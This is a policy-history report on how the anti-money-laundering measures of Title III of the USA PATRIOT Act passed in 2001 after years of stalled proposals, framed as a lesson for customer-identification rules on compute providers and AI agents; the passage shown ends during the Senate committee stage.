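# Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act: how stalled financial surveillance measures passed after September 2001, and what that implies for identifying compute customers and AI agents

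## How US financial surveillance worked before 2001

Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act is the anti-money-laundering part of the law that President George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Its formal name is the International Money Laundering Abatement and Financial Anti-Terrorism Act. Among other things, its forty-odd sections require financial firms to verify their customers' identities, forbid US banks to hold accounts for foreign banks that exist only on paper, and let the Treasury cut a foreign bank off from the US financial system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001*, written six weeks after the signing, several Congresses in a row had examined the money laundering laws, but support for new legislation was insufficient until the attacks. Title III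 also built on a three-decade-old system of financial reporting, and most of its provisions make sense only as repairs or extensions to that system.

### Why banks do the watching

Money laundering means disguising where criminal income came from. Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who led Senate inquiries into the subject, explained at a March 2001 hearing that criminals pass their dirty money through a string of accounts or firms to "lose any link between the money and its source" (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2001). They can then spend it without being questioned about it.

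The US approach relies on banks to notice criminals' cash. Drug dealing and similar crimes produce a lot of cash, which is bulky and hard to spend in large amounts, so much of it eventually has to enter a bank, where staff see it arrive. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, part of a 9/11 Commission staff study, gives two reasons for making banks responsible for reporting suspicious activity: they hold the information, and they know what ordinary business looks like. Lawmakers also thought it less intrusive for banks to watch their own customers and report unusual cases than for the government to look through everyone's accounts.

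The staff judged the system reasonably effective against laundering, provided that banks and regulators carried it out well. Their evidence was mostly that launderers had begun smuggling cash across the border in bulk, using less regulated money-transmitting firms, or splitting deposits among dozens of accounts. These methods are all slower or more expensive than depositing a large sum of cash at a bank. Their use is evidence that the rules pushed launderers towards other methods and made laundering harder, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules reduced crime.

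### What banks had to report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 to limit bank secrecy, amid worry that Americans were using foreign banks to evade tax and hide other crimes. The Act left most of the detail to the Treasury, which may require records that have "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax ...". *Money Laundering* (Murphy, 2002), a summary for Congress, lists the rules the Treasury made under that power. The best known requires a bank to file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. Other rules covered people carrying large sums of cash across the border, accounts held abroad, and purchases of bank checks, money orders and traveler's checks above $3,000. A 1994 law exempted the most routine filings, such as those on transactions with other banks and government bodies.

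A fixed threshold is cheap to apply and also easy to stay under: someone with $50,000 in cash can make six deposits. And until 1986 laundering was not in itself a federal crime, so prosecutors had to rely on the underlying offence or on a reporting violation. The Money Laundering Control Act of that year changed this, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Correspondent Banking* (2001), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic staff, calls it the first law in the world to make laundering an independent crime. It created two offences:

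- Section 1956 of the federal criminal code covers anyone who knowingly carries out a financial transaction with the proceeds of listed crimes. Prosecutors need not prove actual knowledge if they can prove "willful blindness", meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided finding out.
- Section 1957 covers anyone who knowingly handles more than $10,000 of criminal property in a monetary transaction.

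Willful blindness mattered to bankers because a bank that chose not to ask questions could now be prosecuted itself. The same 1986 legislation required banking regulators to make banks set up compliance procedures, and from 1987 each bank needed a written program with internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a named person in charge.

The suspicious activity report came a decade later. Congress authorised it in 1992, and from April 1996 Treasury rules required banks and other depository institutions to file one on any suspicious transaction of at least $5,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, a transaction qualified if the institution suspected that it involved money from illegal activity, was meant to hide such money or evade the Bank Secrecy Act, had no apparent lawful purpose, or was not of the sort the particular customer "would normally be expected to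 engage" in, where the institution knew of no reasonable explanation. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau.

A bank teller may spot a warning sign at the counter, or back-office analysts may use software to find a strange pattern. The 9/11 Commission staff gives the example of a large cash deposit, which is normal for Wal-Mart but highly unusual for someone whose only declared income is a Social Security check. If the bank is still suspicious after a closer look, it has 30 days to file a report, and 30 more if it cannot identify a suspect.

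The last of the 1996 tests is the most demanding, because a bank can't recognize an unusual payment unless it already knows who really owns the account, where the money comes from, and what transactions are normal for that customer. The suspicious activity rule therefore implied a know-your-customer duty, which many banks met informally and to varying degrees. Regulators proposed an explicit know-your-customer rule in December 1998 but withdrew it three months later.

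Coverage was also uneven, with banks bearing most of the burden and brokers, investment companies and money transmitters bearing much less. A 1994 law ordered the Treasury to set up a register of money-transmitting businesses, but FinCEN gave them until 31 December 2001 to join it.

### Who may look at a bank's records

This system lasted only because the courts did not treat bank records as private papers. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and bankers and customers challenged the Bank Secrecy Act under it almost immediately. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Act, finding that requiring banks to keep records was not in itself an illegal search. The Court did not decide how the Fourth Amendment applied when the government sought to obtain those records.

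The Supreme Court case *United States v. Miller* (1976) began in January 1973, when firemen at a burning warehouse in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to the presidents of two banks used by Mitch Miller, who rented the warehouse. The US Attorney's office, not a judge, had filled in the subpoenas. The banks let the agents see Miller's records and copy his checks without telling him. An appeals court held that the trial court should have suppressed this evidence, but the Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two.

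Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, reasoned that the documents were the banks' business records, not Miller's papers, and that Miller had given the information to the banks voluntarily. Powell wrote that the depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another," that the other person will pass the information to the government. It made no difference if the depositor had expected the bank to keep the information confidential.

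Miller's better argument was that the government had first ordered banks to copy their customers' checks and then subpoenaed the copies, and so obtained indirectly what it would have had to seek from him under stricter rules. Powell replied that many banks had always kept such records and that the Act merely made sure they existed. This reply is incomplete, because the same passage concedes that the practice had been declining. Justice William Brennan's dissent drew on a California decision that had reached the opposite result, on the ground that nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account, so disclosure to a bank is hardly a free choice. Powell noted in a footnote that the case concerned narrow subpoenas and that the Court was not ruling on a sweeping official inquiry into people's intimate affairs.

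Congress restored some of the protection for bank records that *Miller* had removed by passing the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which took effect in March 1979. Trubow and Hudson write in *The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978* that the Act was meant to give bank customers "a measure of privacy". A federal agency that wants a customer's records now needs the customer's consent, a subpoena or summons, a search warrant or a formal written request. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without going to a judge, but the U.S. Code requires reason to believe that the records are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry. The agency must also send the customer a copy of the subpoena and a notice of what the inquiry is about, though it may delay the notice in some cases. The customer can then object in court.

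The 1978 privacy law binds only federal authorities and protects only individuals and partnerships of five or fewer people, so companies are not covered. Most importantly for this report, it also exempts any information that a federal statute or rule requires a bank to report. Murphy observes that this in effect writes the Bank Secrecy Act into the privacy law. Banks therefore send currency and suspicious activity reports to the Treasury without a subpoena or notice to the customer, and the 1978 safeguards apply only when an investigator later seeks the underlying records. In 2001, Congress could expand surveillance by requiring more reports, without amending the privacy law or facing any constitutional obstacle that the courts had recognised.

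### What a US bank sees of a foreign bank's customers

All of these rules depended on the bank being able to identify its customer, and often it could not. Foreign banks depend on correspondent accounts, which are accounts that one bank holds at another, to deal in dollars. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, and CHIPS, a private system for large international dollar payments, admit only institutions with a presence in the United States, so a foreign bank with no US office has to go through a bank that has one.

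The payment in this example is imaginary, but its steps follow FinCEN's *Fundamentals of the Funds Transfer Process*. Delmar Trading, a company with an account at a small Caribbean bank, wants to pay $80,000 to a boat dealer in Miami. The Caribbean bank keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York.

1. Delmar gives the order, and the Caribbean bank takes $80,000 off Delmar's balance in its own books.
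2. The Caribbean bank sends the New York bank an instruction over SWIFT, the network that banks use for cross-border messages. SWIFT carries the message only and moves no money.
3. The New York bank takes $80,000 out of the Caribbean bank's correspondent account, copies the details into a Fedwire message, and pays the dealer's bank in Miami.
4. The Miami bank credits the boat dealer.

The New York bank sees the amount, the date, the banks involved and any names the message gives for the payer and the payee. It does not see who owns Delmar, how Delmar got the $80,000, whether Delmar often buys boats, or whether the Caribbean bank checked that Delmar's papers were real. Any record of this would be in the Caribbean bank's files. The New York bank's customer is the Caribbean bank, whose business is sending money for other people, so the 1996 question about what a customer would normally do is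 almost no help in judging Delmar's payment. A US investigator could subpoena the wire message in New York, but would need help from the Caribbean bank or its government to get the rest.

If the Caribbean bank lets another foreign bank use its New York account, the New York bank may be moving money for an institution it has never heard of. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found cases of this. One involved Hanover Bank, a shell bank, meaning a bank with no physical presence in any country. It had an Antiguan licence but no physical office or regular paid staff, and operated mainly out of its owner's home in Ireland. It reached the dollar system through a Jersey bank's account at a US bank. American banks rarely asked their foreign clients about such arrangements. They tended to accept a foreign banking licence as proof of good standing, and examined a foreign bank's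 management and finances closely mainly when lending to it. Their checks were much lighter for wire transfers, which earned them a fee and put little of their own money at risk.

The staff started from criminal indictments and court pleadings when choosing their ten case histories, so the cases don't show how common the abuse was. The structural weakness does not depend on those cases. Levin said in the *Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2001), a few days after the hearings, that criminals could use a foreign bank's account to do indirectly what they could not readily do directly. Some of the big New York-style "money center" banks handled as much as $1 trillion in wire transfers a day, and their wire room staff usually knew neither the customer nor the purpose of a payment.

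### Policy windows

By early 2001 the gaps were well known, and Levin's staff had described one of them in some 450 pages. The standard account in political science of why a known gap stays open for years and then closes in weeks comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) summarise in *Multiple streams analysis*. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics run as separate "streams", each at its own speed, and rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, work out a solution and then adopt it. Attention to a problem can jump overnight, often after a disaster. A workable proposal takes years, because specialists, staffers and interest groups have to argue it into a form that seems feasible, affordable and acceptable. The politics depend on the public mood and on who holds power. Major change becomes possible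 when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment meet in a "policy window", which is usually short. Advocates therefore prepare their proposals in advance and, in Kingdon's phrase, "lie in wait" for a problem to attach them to. Most windows close before anyone has used them, and Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, likewise argues that an event like September 11 opens a window but does not automatically change policy. The theory's terms are loose enough to fit almost any law after the fact, so it is safer to use it as a list of things to check than as an explanation. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the complaint that many studies use its concepts without defining or measuring them consistently.

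Title III raises two questions. The first is why its measures passed in October 2001, after similar ones had found too little support in several earlier Congresses. The second is what current proposals on artificial intelligence would need in order to become law as quickly after a serious AI incident. These proposals would make compute providers (companies that rent out computing power) establish who their customers are, and would tie AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, including spending money) to a responsible person or company.

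## The proposals that failed, 1998 to August 2001

In 1998 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 4005 by voice vote. The bill would have ordered the government to write know-your-customer rules for banks, but the Senate never took it up. Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, had dissented in committee. According to *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy 2001), he doubted that more reporting would do much against the drug trade, and worried about the paperwork and about hackers getting into the files. The bank regulators went ahead without the Senate, having decided that they could base a know-your-customer rule on a 1986 law requiring them to make banks set up Bank Secrecy Act procedures.

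### The know-your-customer rule

On 7 December 1998 four agencies published almost identical proposals: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Federal Reserve (1998) gave each bank it supervised until 1 April 2000 to adopt a written program, approved by the bank's board of directors. Under the program the bank would:

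1. establish who each customer was;
2. find out where the customer's money came from;
3. work out which transactions were normal and expected for that customer;
4. monitor the account for transactions that did not fit;
5. decide whether those were suspicious and, if so, report them under the 1996 rules.

Only the reporting was already an explicit general duty.

The bank would normally check a new customer's government-issued photo identity document and keep a copy. If the person refused to give the information, the bank should not open the account. Existing customers would not have to show documents, because the bank could work out their habits from its own records. The amount of checking was supposed to vary with the risk. If someone's only deposits were a salary, the bank could record "payroll" as the source of funds, set limits for accounts of that type, and review only transactions that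 exceeded them. For a rich private client who received money from many places, it might have to review nearly every transaction.

"Customer" also included the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owned or controlled the account, even if it was in another name. A bank would have to identify the investors in an offshore fund that had only a few, but not every shareholder in a large mutual fund.

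The Federal Reserve thought the rule would help banks that already asked these questions. Some of them had found it hard to get answers when other banks didn't ask, and a rule for all banks would remove that disadvantage. The Federal Reserve conceded that some customers might see the procedures as "an unnecessary intrusion into their privacy".

That turned out to be an understatement. The FDIC alone received 254,394 comments, only 105 of them in favour, according to its withdrawal notice, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). The Federal Reserve (1999) counted more than 17,000 comments on its own version. Most of the FDIC's commenters were private citizens who called the rule an invasion of privacy. Some added that it would not stop money laundering, or that banks would pass the cost on to them. These counts don't measure public opinion, since people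 who don't mind a rule seldom write in about it, but a quarter of a million comments was extraordinary for a banking regulation.

Every bank that commented also opposed the rule. The banks complained about the expense, especially for small banks, and feared losing customers to brokers and other firms that the rule did not cover. They wanted their staff free to prepare their computers for the year 2000. They also called the rule redundant, saying they already knew their customers and had adequate procedures. That claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint about expense, although both could be true if the large banks had such procedures and the small ones did not.

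Congress moved against the rule before the comment period had ended. Senator James Jeffords, a Vermont Republican, introduced S. 466, which would have barred any such rule from taking effect without a further act of Congress. On 4 March 1999 the House Banking Committee added an amendment to kill the rule to a large financial services bill. The same day, an unnamed senator blocked a separate bill by Wayne Allard, a Colorado Republican. Allard had warned of "'big brother' looking into every piggy bank in America", in the words of *Unknown Senator Squelches Allard Bank Bill*, a wire story reposted by the Media Awareness Project.

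Allard tried again the next day, with an amendment to an education bill. His co-sponsor was Phil Gramm of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who argued that the rule would violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Gramm also told the Senate that unemployed officials from the former Soviet Union were now "running the banking authorities of this country", according to the Media Awareness Project's *Senators Condemn New Rule For Banks*.

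The Senate sided with Allard and Gramm 88 to 0, but only in a procedural vote on whether to set the amendment aside. Democrats then blocked a vote on adopting it, so it never had the force of law, according to another reposted report, Media Awareness Project's *Senate Vote Directs Regulators To Drop Proposed Banking*.

The 88 also included at least one firm supporter of know-your-customer programs, Carl Levin, who had voted with Gramm. In a Senate speech on 8 March, he explained his position with two examples. If a stranger walks in with a million dollars in small bills and wants it wired abroad, the bank should find out who he is before sending the money. If a longtime customer with a modest savings account deposits $3,000, the bank should not report it. Levin thought regulators could easily write a rule that distinguished these cases, perhaps by exempting customers below a set amount. He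 also wanted to stop banks from using the information to sell things. The December proposal had neither protection. But Allard's amendment also banned any "substantially similar" rule, and Levin feared that regulators would read this as a ban on all know-your-customer rules.

The FDIC's chairwoman, Donna Tanoue, gave way on the same day. "The public has spoken very loudly and clearly," she said, as quoted in the Associated Press's *FDIC Chief Yields On New Rules* (1999). All four agencies withdrew the proposal on 23 March. In their joint statement, published by the OCC (1999), they said their support for the Bank Secrecy Act had not weakened.

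By then several lawmakers also wanted to cut back the suspicious activity reports that banks had been filing since 1996. Within minutes of the withdrawal, Treasury officials were defending those reports to journalists on a conference call, according to American Banker's *As Know-Your-Customer Dies, Treasury Defends Existing Rules*. One official, speaking anonymously, argued that money laundering fuelled terrorist organisations as well as drug dealers and mobsters. After that, Tanoue and the Comptroller of the Currency, John Hawke, preferred to leave the subject alone. The 9/11 Commission's *Government Efforts Before and After the September 11 Attacks*, another part of its staff study, concludes that the episode made regulators hesitant about later measures.

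### H.R. 3886 and the special measures

Five months later, in August 1999, money laundering returned to the agenda when news broke that federal investigators were looking into suspicious Russian money at the Bank of New York. About $7 billion had passed through the bank, much of it by way of accounts in offshore secrecy havens, according to the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' report on the bill that followed, *International Counter-Money Laundering and Foreign Anticorruption Act of 2000* (2000). One of those havens was Nauru, a Pacific island of 10,850 people. The deputy chairman of Russia's central bank reportedly estimated that $70 billion had gone from Russian banks to Nauru-chartered ones in 1998.

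Jim Leach, the Iowa Republican who chaired the House Banking Committee, and John LaFalce of New York, its senior Democrat, introduced a bill that September. They reworked it with the Clinton Treasury into H.R. 3886. Unlike the know-your-customer rule, it targeted foreign banks and foreign money.

The Treasury at the time had a weak tool and a very strong one. It could issue an advisory asking banks to look harder at certain transactions, or the president could declare a national emergency and block all dealings with a target. H.R. 3886 filled the gap between them. If the Treasury Secretary found reasonable grounds to consider a foreign country, a foreign bank or a type of international transaction a "primary money laundering concern", he could impose any of five special measures on US institutions dealing with it:

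1. keep records of the transactions, or report them;
2. take reasonable steps to identify the beneficial owners of accounts held by foreigners;
3. identify the foreign bank's customers who use a payable-through account, which is an account at a US bank that a foreign bank lets its own customers use directly;
4. identify the customers whose money passes through an ordinary correspondent account, and collect the same information about them as about the US bank's own customers;
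5. refuse to open or keep such accounts, or do so only on conditions.

The fourth measure would have let the Treasury demand to know who was behind a payment from a Caribbean bank, which the New York bank in the earlier example could not see. The fifth would have let the Treasury close the account.

The drafters had tried hard not to alarm the banks. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consult the chairman of the Federal Reserve and consider the cost to US banks, including whether they would lose business to foreign competitors. The Secretary would also have to notify Congress within ten days of acting. Banks worried that they might have to trace every beneficial owner of an account, so the text called only for "reasonable and practicable" steps. Neither that phrase nor "beneficial ownership" had a settled legal meaning, and the committee left the Treasury to define both.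 The Congressional Budget Office put the cost to the government at about $2 million a year, mainly because it expected the Treasury to use the powers rarely. It thought the cost to banks would be modest too, but was not confident because that depended on what the Treasury chose to do.

On 8 June 2000 the committee approved the bill by 31 votes to 1, with Paul opposed. Tom Campbell, a California Republican, voted for the bill and then signed Paul's written dissent, which ends by opposing it. Republicans Bob Barr of Georgia and Walter Jones of North Carolina also signed the dissent.

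Besides raising privacy concerns, the dissenters objected that Congress was giving the Treasury a power with no minimum transaction size, when Congress should decide such matters itself. They also thought the international bodies campaigning against offshore centres were more concerned about low taxes than about drugs, and quoted the prime minister of Barbados, who called the campaign "institutional imperialism".

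The dissenters also criticized the existing system for producing too much paperwork. Banks had filed nearly 13 million currency transaction reports the year before, each taking about 24 minutes including record-keeping. The $10,000 threshold dated from 1970 and would have been about $45,000 if adjusted for inflation. According to Lawrence Lindsey, a former Federal Reserve governor whom the dissenters cited, fewer than a thousandth of one per cent of the reports were ever used in a money laundering conviction. That would be fewer than 130 of the year's 13 million. The figure leaves out reports that helped start an investigation or prove another crime, so it understates their use by an unknown amount.

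The dissenters had first tried to remove the words "know your customer" from the manuals that bank examiners used. Campbell dropped the idea after a debate over whether it belonged in the bill. The committee did agree to put a privacy advocate on the group that advised the Treasury on the Bank Secrecy Act, and to open its meetings.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) expected a House vote in mid-July and wrote to every member urging a no vote. Its *Letter to the House on Financial Privacy* (2000) objects that the bill would give the government more personal financial information without a judge's approval or any evidence of a crime. It also objects to wider legal immunity for banks that report their customers, which would give banks another reason to report.

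The ACLU overstated some of this. It claimed that many, if not most, innocent $5,000 transactions already met the test for a suspicious activity report, but it also put the number of reports at about 100,000 a year. Both could be true only if banks were ignoring the rule on an enormous scale. The ACLU was right that nothing in H.R. 3886 would stop regulators from bringing back the know-your-customer rule for foreign transactions. The third and fourth special measures came close to bringing it back themselves, at least for banks and countries that the Treasury had singled out.

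The House never voted on H.R. 3886, and a Senate counterpart died in Gramm's Banking Committee. In August 2001, American Banker's *In Focus* reported that Gramm had "single-handedly killed" the legislation. That may slightly overstate his role, because he did not decide what the House voted on, but House leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill he was certain to stop.

The 9/11 Commission's staff describe a "Money Laundering Control Act of 2000", which the Treasury promoted at the end of the Clinton years and which would have put controls on foreign banks' US accounts. They say it had broad bipartisan support in the House but failed in the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman opposed further regulation of banks. This description fits H.R. 3886 and its Senate counterpart. The staff probably got the name wrong, since the Money Laundering Control Act dates from 1986. If they meant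 H.R. 3886, the broad House support was support in committee.

LaFalce reintroduced the plan in 2001 as H.R. 1114, and John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a very similar bill in the Senate, S. 398.

### The register of money transmitters

Congress had already passed the law behind the next measure, but the Treasury took years to carry it out. In 1994 Congress told it to regulate money services businesses, which include check cashers, sellers of money orders, firms that wire money, and hawala dealers, who move money abroad through informal networks, often from a neighbourhood shop. These businesses gave criminals an obvious way to avoid the banks. Investigators had seen criminals' use of them rise markedly, and drug traffickers liked them because they were cheap and carried little risk. In 1997 a study that FinCEN commissioned described the same danger.

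The Treasury published draft rules in 1997 and a final rule in 1999, with a starting date of 31 December 2001. In the summer of 2001 it announced a further delay of six months for registration and nine months for suspicious activity reports, according to a footnote by the 9/11 Commission staff. The businesses would then have begun registering in the middle of 2002, about eight years after Congress asked for it. These delays happened without a committee chairman blocking the rules or large numbers of people writing to oppose them.

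### Levin's investigations and S. 1371

Levin spent these years collecting evidence. As the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he did not control its agenda while the Republicans held the majority, but his staff spent almost three years investigating the subject. He described the results in a Senate speech on 3 August 2001, printed in the Congressional Record (2001).

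Their first inquiry, which led to a 1999 report, covered private banking, a service for clients who typically deposit $1 million or more. It focused on Citibank, then the largest US bank. One client, Raul Salinas, the brother of a former president of Mexico, put almost $100 million into his accounts there. The bank referred to him internally as "Confidential Client Number 2", and one private banker in London worked on a Salinas account for years without knowing who owned it. Citibank let Salinas's future wife, using an assumed name, wire his money through the bank's own administrative accounts, so his name did not appear on the transfers. Three sons of Sani Abacha, Nigeria's former military ruler, were also clients and deposited more than $110 million.

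The staff also found a gap in U.S. money laundering law, which did not list bribery or theft by foreign officials among the crimes whose proceeds were illegal to launder. A corrupt minister could therefore keep bribes or stolen funds in New York without violating that law.

The second inquiry produced the 450-page report on correspondent banking and three days of hearings in March 2001. Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chaired the subcommittee, credited Levin with starting them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Role of U.S. Correspondent Banking in International Money Laundering* (2001) lists witnesses including executives from Citibank, Chase Manhattan and Bank of America, and officials from the Treasury and Justice Departments.

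It also includes John Mathewson, who had owned a bank in the Cayman Islands and pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. Mathewson charged clients about $5,000 to set up a shell company and another $3,000 a year to run it. He told the senators that nobody would pay that for an account they could have free at home unless they wanted secrecy. He believed that all of his clients were evading tax. Mathewson was not a neutral witness, since he had spent five years helping prosecutors pursue those same clients, but his prices are good evidence that they were buying secrecy. He also said that offshore banks could not do business without correspondent banks, and that the United States could cut off their access if it had the political will.

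The report's case histories include M.A. Bank, a shell bank with a Cayman licence that no regulator had examined in ten years. It moved hundreds of millions of dollars for Argentine clients through an account at Citibank in New York, including $7.7 million in drug money. When the Cayman authorities decided to close it, they did not at first know where to go because it had no office. They eventually sent teams to Uruguay and Argentina to look for its records.

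The bill that Levin introduced that August, S. 1371, followed these findings closely. It would have:

- added foreign bribery and theft of public funds to the list of crimes behind a laundering charge;
- barred US banks from opening accounts for foreign shell banks;
- required extra checks before a US bank opened a private account of $1 million or more for a foreigner, or a correspondent account for an offshore bank or a bank in a country with weak controls;
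- made banks keep a record in the United States of who their foreign account holders were;
- stopped clients from moving money anonymously through a bank's administrative accounts;
- let the government confiscate a depositor's money in a foreign bank's US account under the same rules as money in any other US account.

H.R. 3886 would have let the Treasury decide which foreign banks to restrict. S. 1371 would have written the restrictions into law and applied them to every US bank, which partly met the dissenters' complaint about discretion, but not the one about privacy. Some of the bill would also have required little change at some big banks. Bank of America and Chase Manhattan already refused to deal with shell banks, though Citibank still accepted them.

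Levin's co-sponsors were two other Democrats, Paul Sarbanes of Maryland and Bill Nelson of Florida, and three Republicans: Charles Grassley of Iowa, Jon Kyl of Arizona and Mike DeWine of Ohio. The Senate sent the bill to the Banking Committee, where the earlier one had died.

### August 2001

Gramm no longer ran that committee. Jeffords had left the Republican Party that spring, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate in June and made Sarbanes chairman. Sarbanes planned to hold hearings on S. 1371 in September.

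The new administration's position was less clear. Paul O'Neill, President Bush's Treasury Secretary, had announced a broad review of how the government enforced the money laundering laws at the start of the year. American Banker took his remarks to imply that much of the system, including both kinds of bank report, was hardly worth the trouble. Sarbanes and Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, wrote to O'Neill that they were "disturbed" by signs that the Treasury was weakening a longstanding policy.

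By the summer O'Neill sounded different, telling Levin's subcommittee on 18 July that the administration was committed to "aggressive enforcement". Michael Chertoff, testifying for the Justice Department, told the same hearing that the money laundering statutes needed updating. In August Attorney General John Ashcroft asked Congress to make it a crime to smuggle cash in bulk, which Marge Roukema, a New Jersey Republican, had proposed as an amendment to H.R. 3886 and then withdrawn. He also wanted to make it a crime to move more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds by interstate highway, and to prosecute people for laundering the proceeds of any serious crime, wherever it had taken place. Ashcroft's proposals dealt mostly with criminals and prosecutors, and would have required much less of banks than Levin's bill. A lawyer for the American Bankers Association had no objection to tougher action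 against launderers, though bankers were divided about new laws in general.

Lindsey, now Bush's chief economic adviser, had warned in the *Financial Times* in 1999 that the government's measures could lead to "Orwellian" surveillance. People outside the White House did not seem to know whether he had changed his mind. "I don't know if Larry Lindsey is on board," one observer told *American Banker*, "but everybody else is."

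Observers expected the annual money laundering strategy, due in early September, to list the laws the administration wanted. The Treasury published the strategy that month, and none of its 50 pages discusses terrorist financing.

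## From 11 September to 26 October 2001: how the measures passed

The Treasury had planned to send the strategy to Congress on Wednesday 12 September, and Sarbanes had scheduled a Banking Committee hearing on it for the same day, but both were delayed. People who knew the document told the Los Angeles Times (*Anti-Money-Laundering Rules to Change*) that it promised long-delayed rules for early 2002. These would require securities firms, casinos, check cashers and money transmitters to report suspicious transactions, as banks already did. The Treasury also wanted to add foreign bribery and theft of government funds to the crimes that could underlie a money laundering charge, as Levin's bill would have done. The article mentions no Treasury plan to ban shell banks or revive the special measures.

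### The freeze order and the hearings

Ashcroft gave Congress the administration's anti-terrorism proposals on 19 September. In the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed ten ways Congress had improved on them. One was "We added money laundering." Chertoff said the administration's package already made it clearer that the laundering laws applied to groups that help terrorists, so Leahy presumably meant the wider measures on banks.

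On 24 September Bush ordered a freeze on the assets of 27 groups and individuals without waiting for Congress, using a law that lets the president block transactions in a national emergency. Sarbanes understood that Bush had issued the order at midnight and announced it in the morning so that the owners could not move their money first. The order also threatened foreign banks with the loss of their US business if they refused to cooperate. Bush soon put the amount blocked in the United States at $6 million. O'Neill told a House hearing on 3 October that the Treasury was looking at over $13 million in the country, though some banks had not yet answered.

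The government can freeze the assets only of people it has already identified. Michael Oxley, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, pointed out that Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda had been on the Treasury's blocking list for a couple of years. Any part they had played in financing the attacks had still gone unnoticed.

Sarbanes held his postponed hearing on 26 September. In the transcript, the Senate Banking Committee's *The Administration's National Money Laundering Strategy for 2001* (2002), Levin tries to connect correspondent accounts with bin Laden. In the early 1990s, a Sudanese bank that bin Laden reportedly part-owned had wired $250,000 to a bank in Texas. An associate used the money to buy an airplane and flew it to bin Laden. The United States later barred its banks from dealing with Sudan, but Levin said the Sudanese bank could still reach the US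 banking system through an account at another foreign bank. This was a good example of the gap his staff had described, although the transfer was most of a decade old.

Grassley admitted that before 11 September he would probably have come to talk about drug money. He said that passing the bills had been "an important thing to do" two weeks earlier and was now "an imperative". He also stressed that nobody had written them in a hurry. Kerry called the moment "the best opportunity we have had ever". The situation closely matches Kingdon's idea of a policy window.

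Gramm did not oppose the bills. He said the previous year's legislation had been stopped by essentially "one issue", the Treasury Secretary's power to act alone against a foreign bank or country without having to justify it. Gramm now wanted the Secretary to issue findings that the people affected could challenge in court, or to show any secret evidence to a judge in private. He also said that if the government mistakenly froze the money of a "Bobby bin Loden" from Iraan, Texas, it should let him explain the mistake promptly and compensate him for any harm to his business.

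Supporters readily accepted this. Kerry, Levin and Jimmy Gurulé, the Treasury's under secretary for enforcement, agreed that the bills needed due process. Sarbanes's only condition was that banks get their chance to object after the Treasury had acted, since otherwise the money would be gone. When O'Neill asked for the same addition a week later, LaFalce replied, "That could be accommodated."

Gramm's explanation was probably incomplete. If it were complete, one more clause could have saved H.R. 3886 in 2000, which is hard to reconcile with his broader opposition to regulating banks. More likely, due process was the one objection he could still comfortably raise after the attacks. Allard, who had led the Senate campaign against the know-your-customer rule, congratulated Sarbanes on the hearing and asked for someone to measure how well new rules worked.

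The Treasury made one change without a vote. Evan Bayh, an Indiana Democrat, asked why it had given money services businesses until 30 June 2002 to register. Gurulé explained that the rules affected about 200,000 businesses, many of them small family shops, and that FinCEN had wanted time to teach them the rules and to prepare for their reports. But "the world is different", he said. The Treasury had gone back to the original date of 31 December 2001, although the shops were no better prepared than they had been in the summer.

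The House Financial Services Committee's *Dismantling the Financial Infrastructure of Global Terrorism* (2002) records the hearing of 3 October, the day Oxley and LaFalce introduced a joint bill. Their bill included the special measures from H.R. 3886, which O'Neill said the administration would support with the due process clause. Oxley doubted that the existing laundering laws suited terrorism, because they seemed to him better at detecting crimes that produce a lot of money than an unconventional operation that spends it. He promised that the committee would not "throw in the legislative kitchen sink".

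According to the Congressional Record's *Financial Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001), the version of the bill that reached the House floor two weeks later had 43 substantive sections. Some dealt with counterfeit money, one with guarding Federal Reserve buildings, and one with a study of how banks process checks.

### What the Senate committee left out

All 21 members of the Senate Banking Committee, including Gramm and Allard, voted for the committee's own bill on 4 October. But the committee did not accept all of its members' proposals, according to the news agency UPI (2001).

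Schumer proposed an amendment to restrict access to US banks from countries whose laws made them havens for secret accounts. At the September hearing he had worried that terrorists would move their money to any large country that refused to cooperate, and had suggested considering penalties for such countries. A short list of places the amendment might affect included the Cayman Islands, but also Israel, Lebanon, Ukraine, Indonesia and the Philippines. Gramm called the amendment "Draconian". Sarbanes also opposed it, and Schumer withdrew it.

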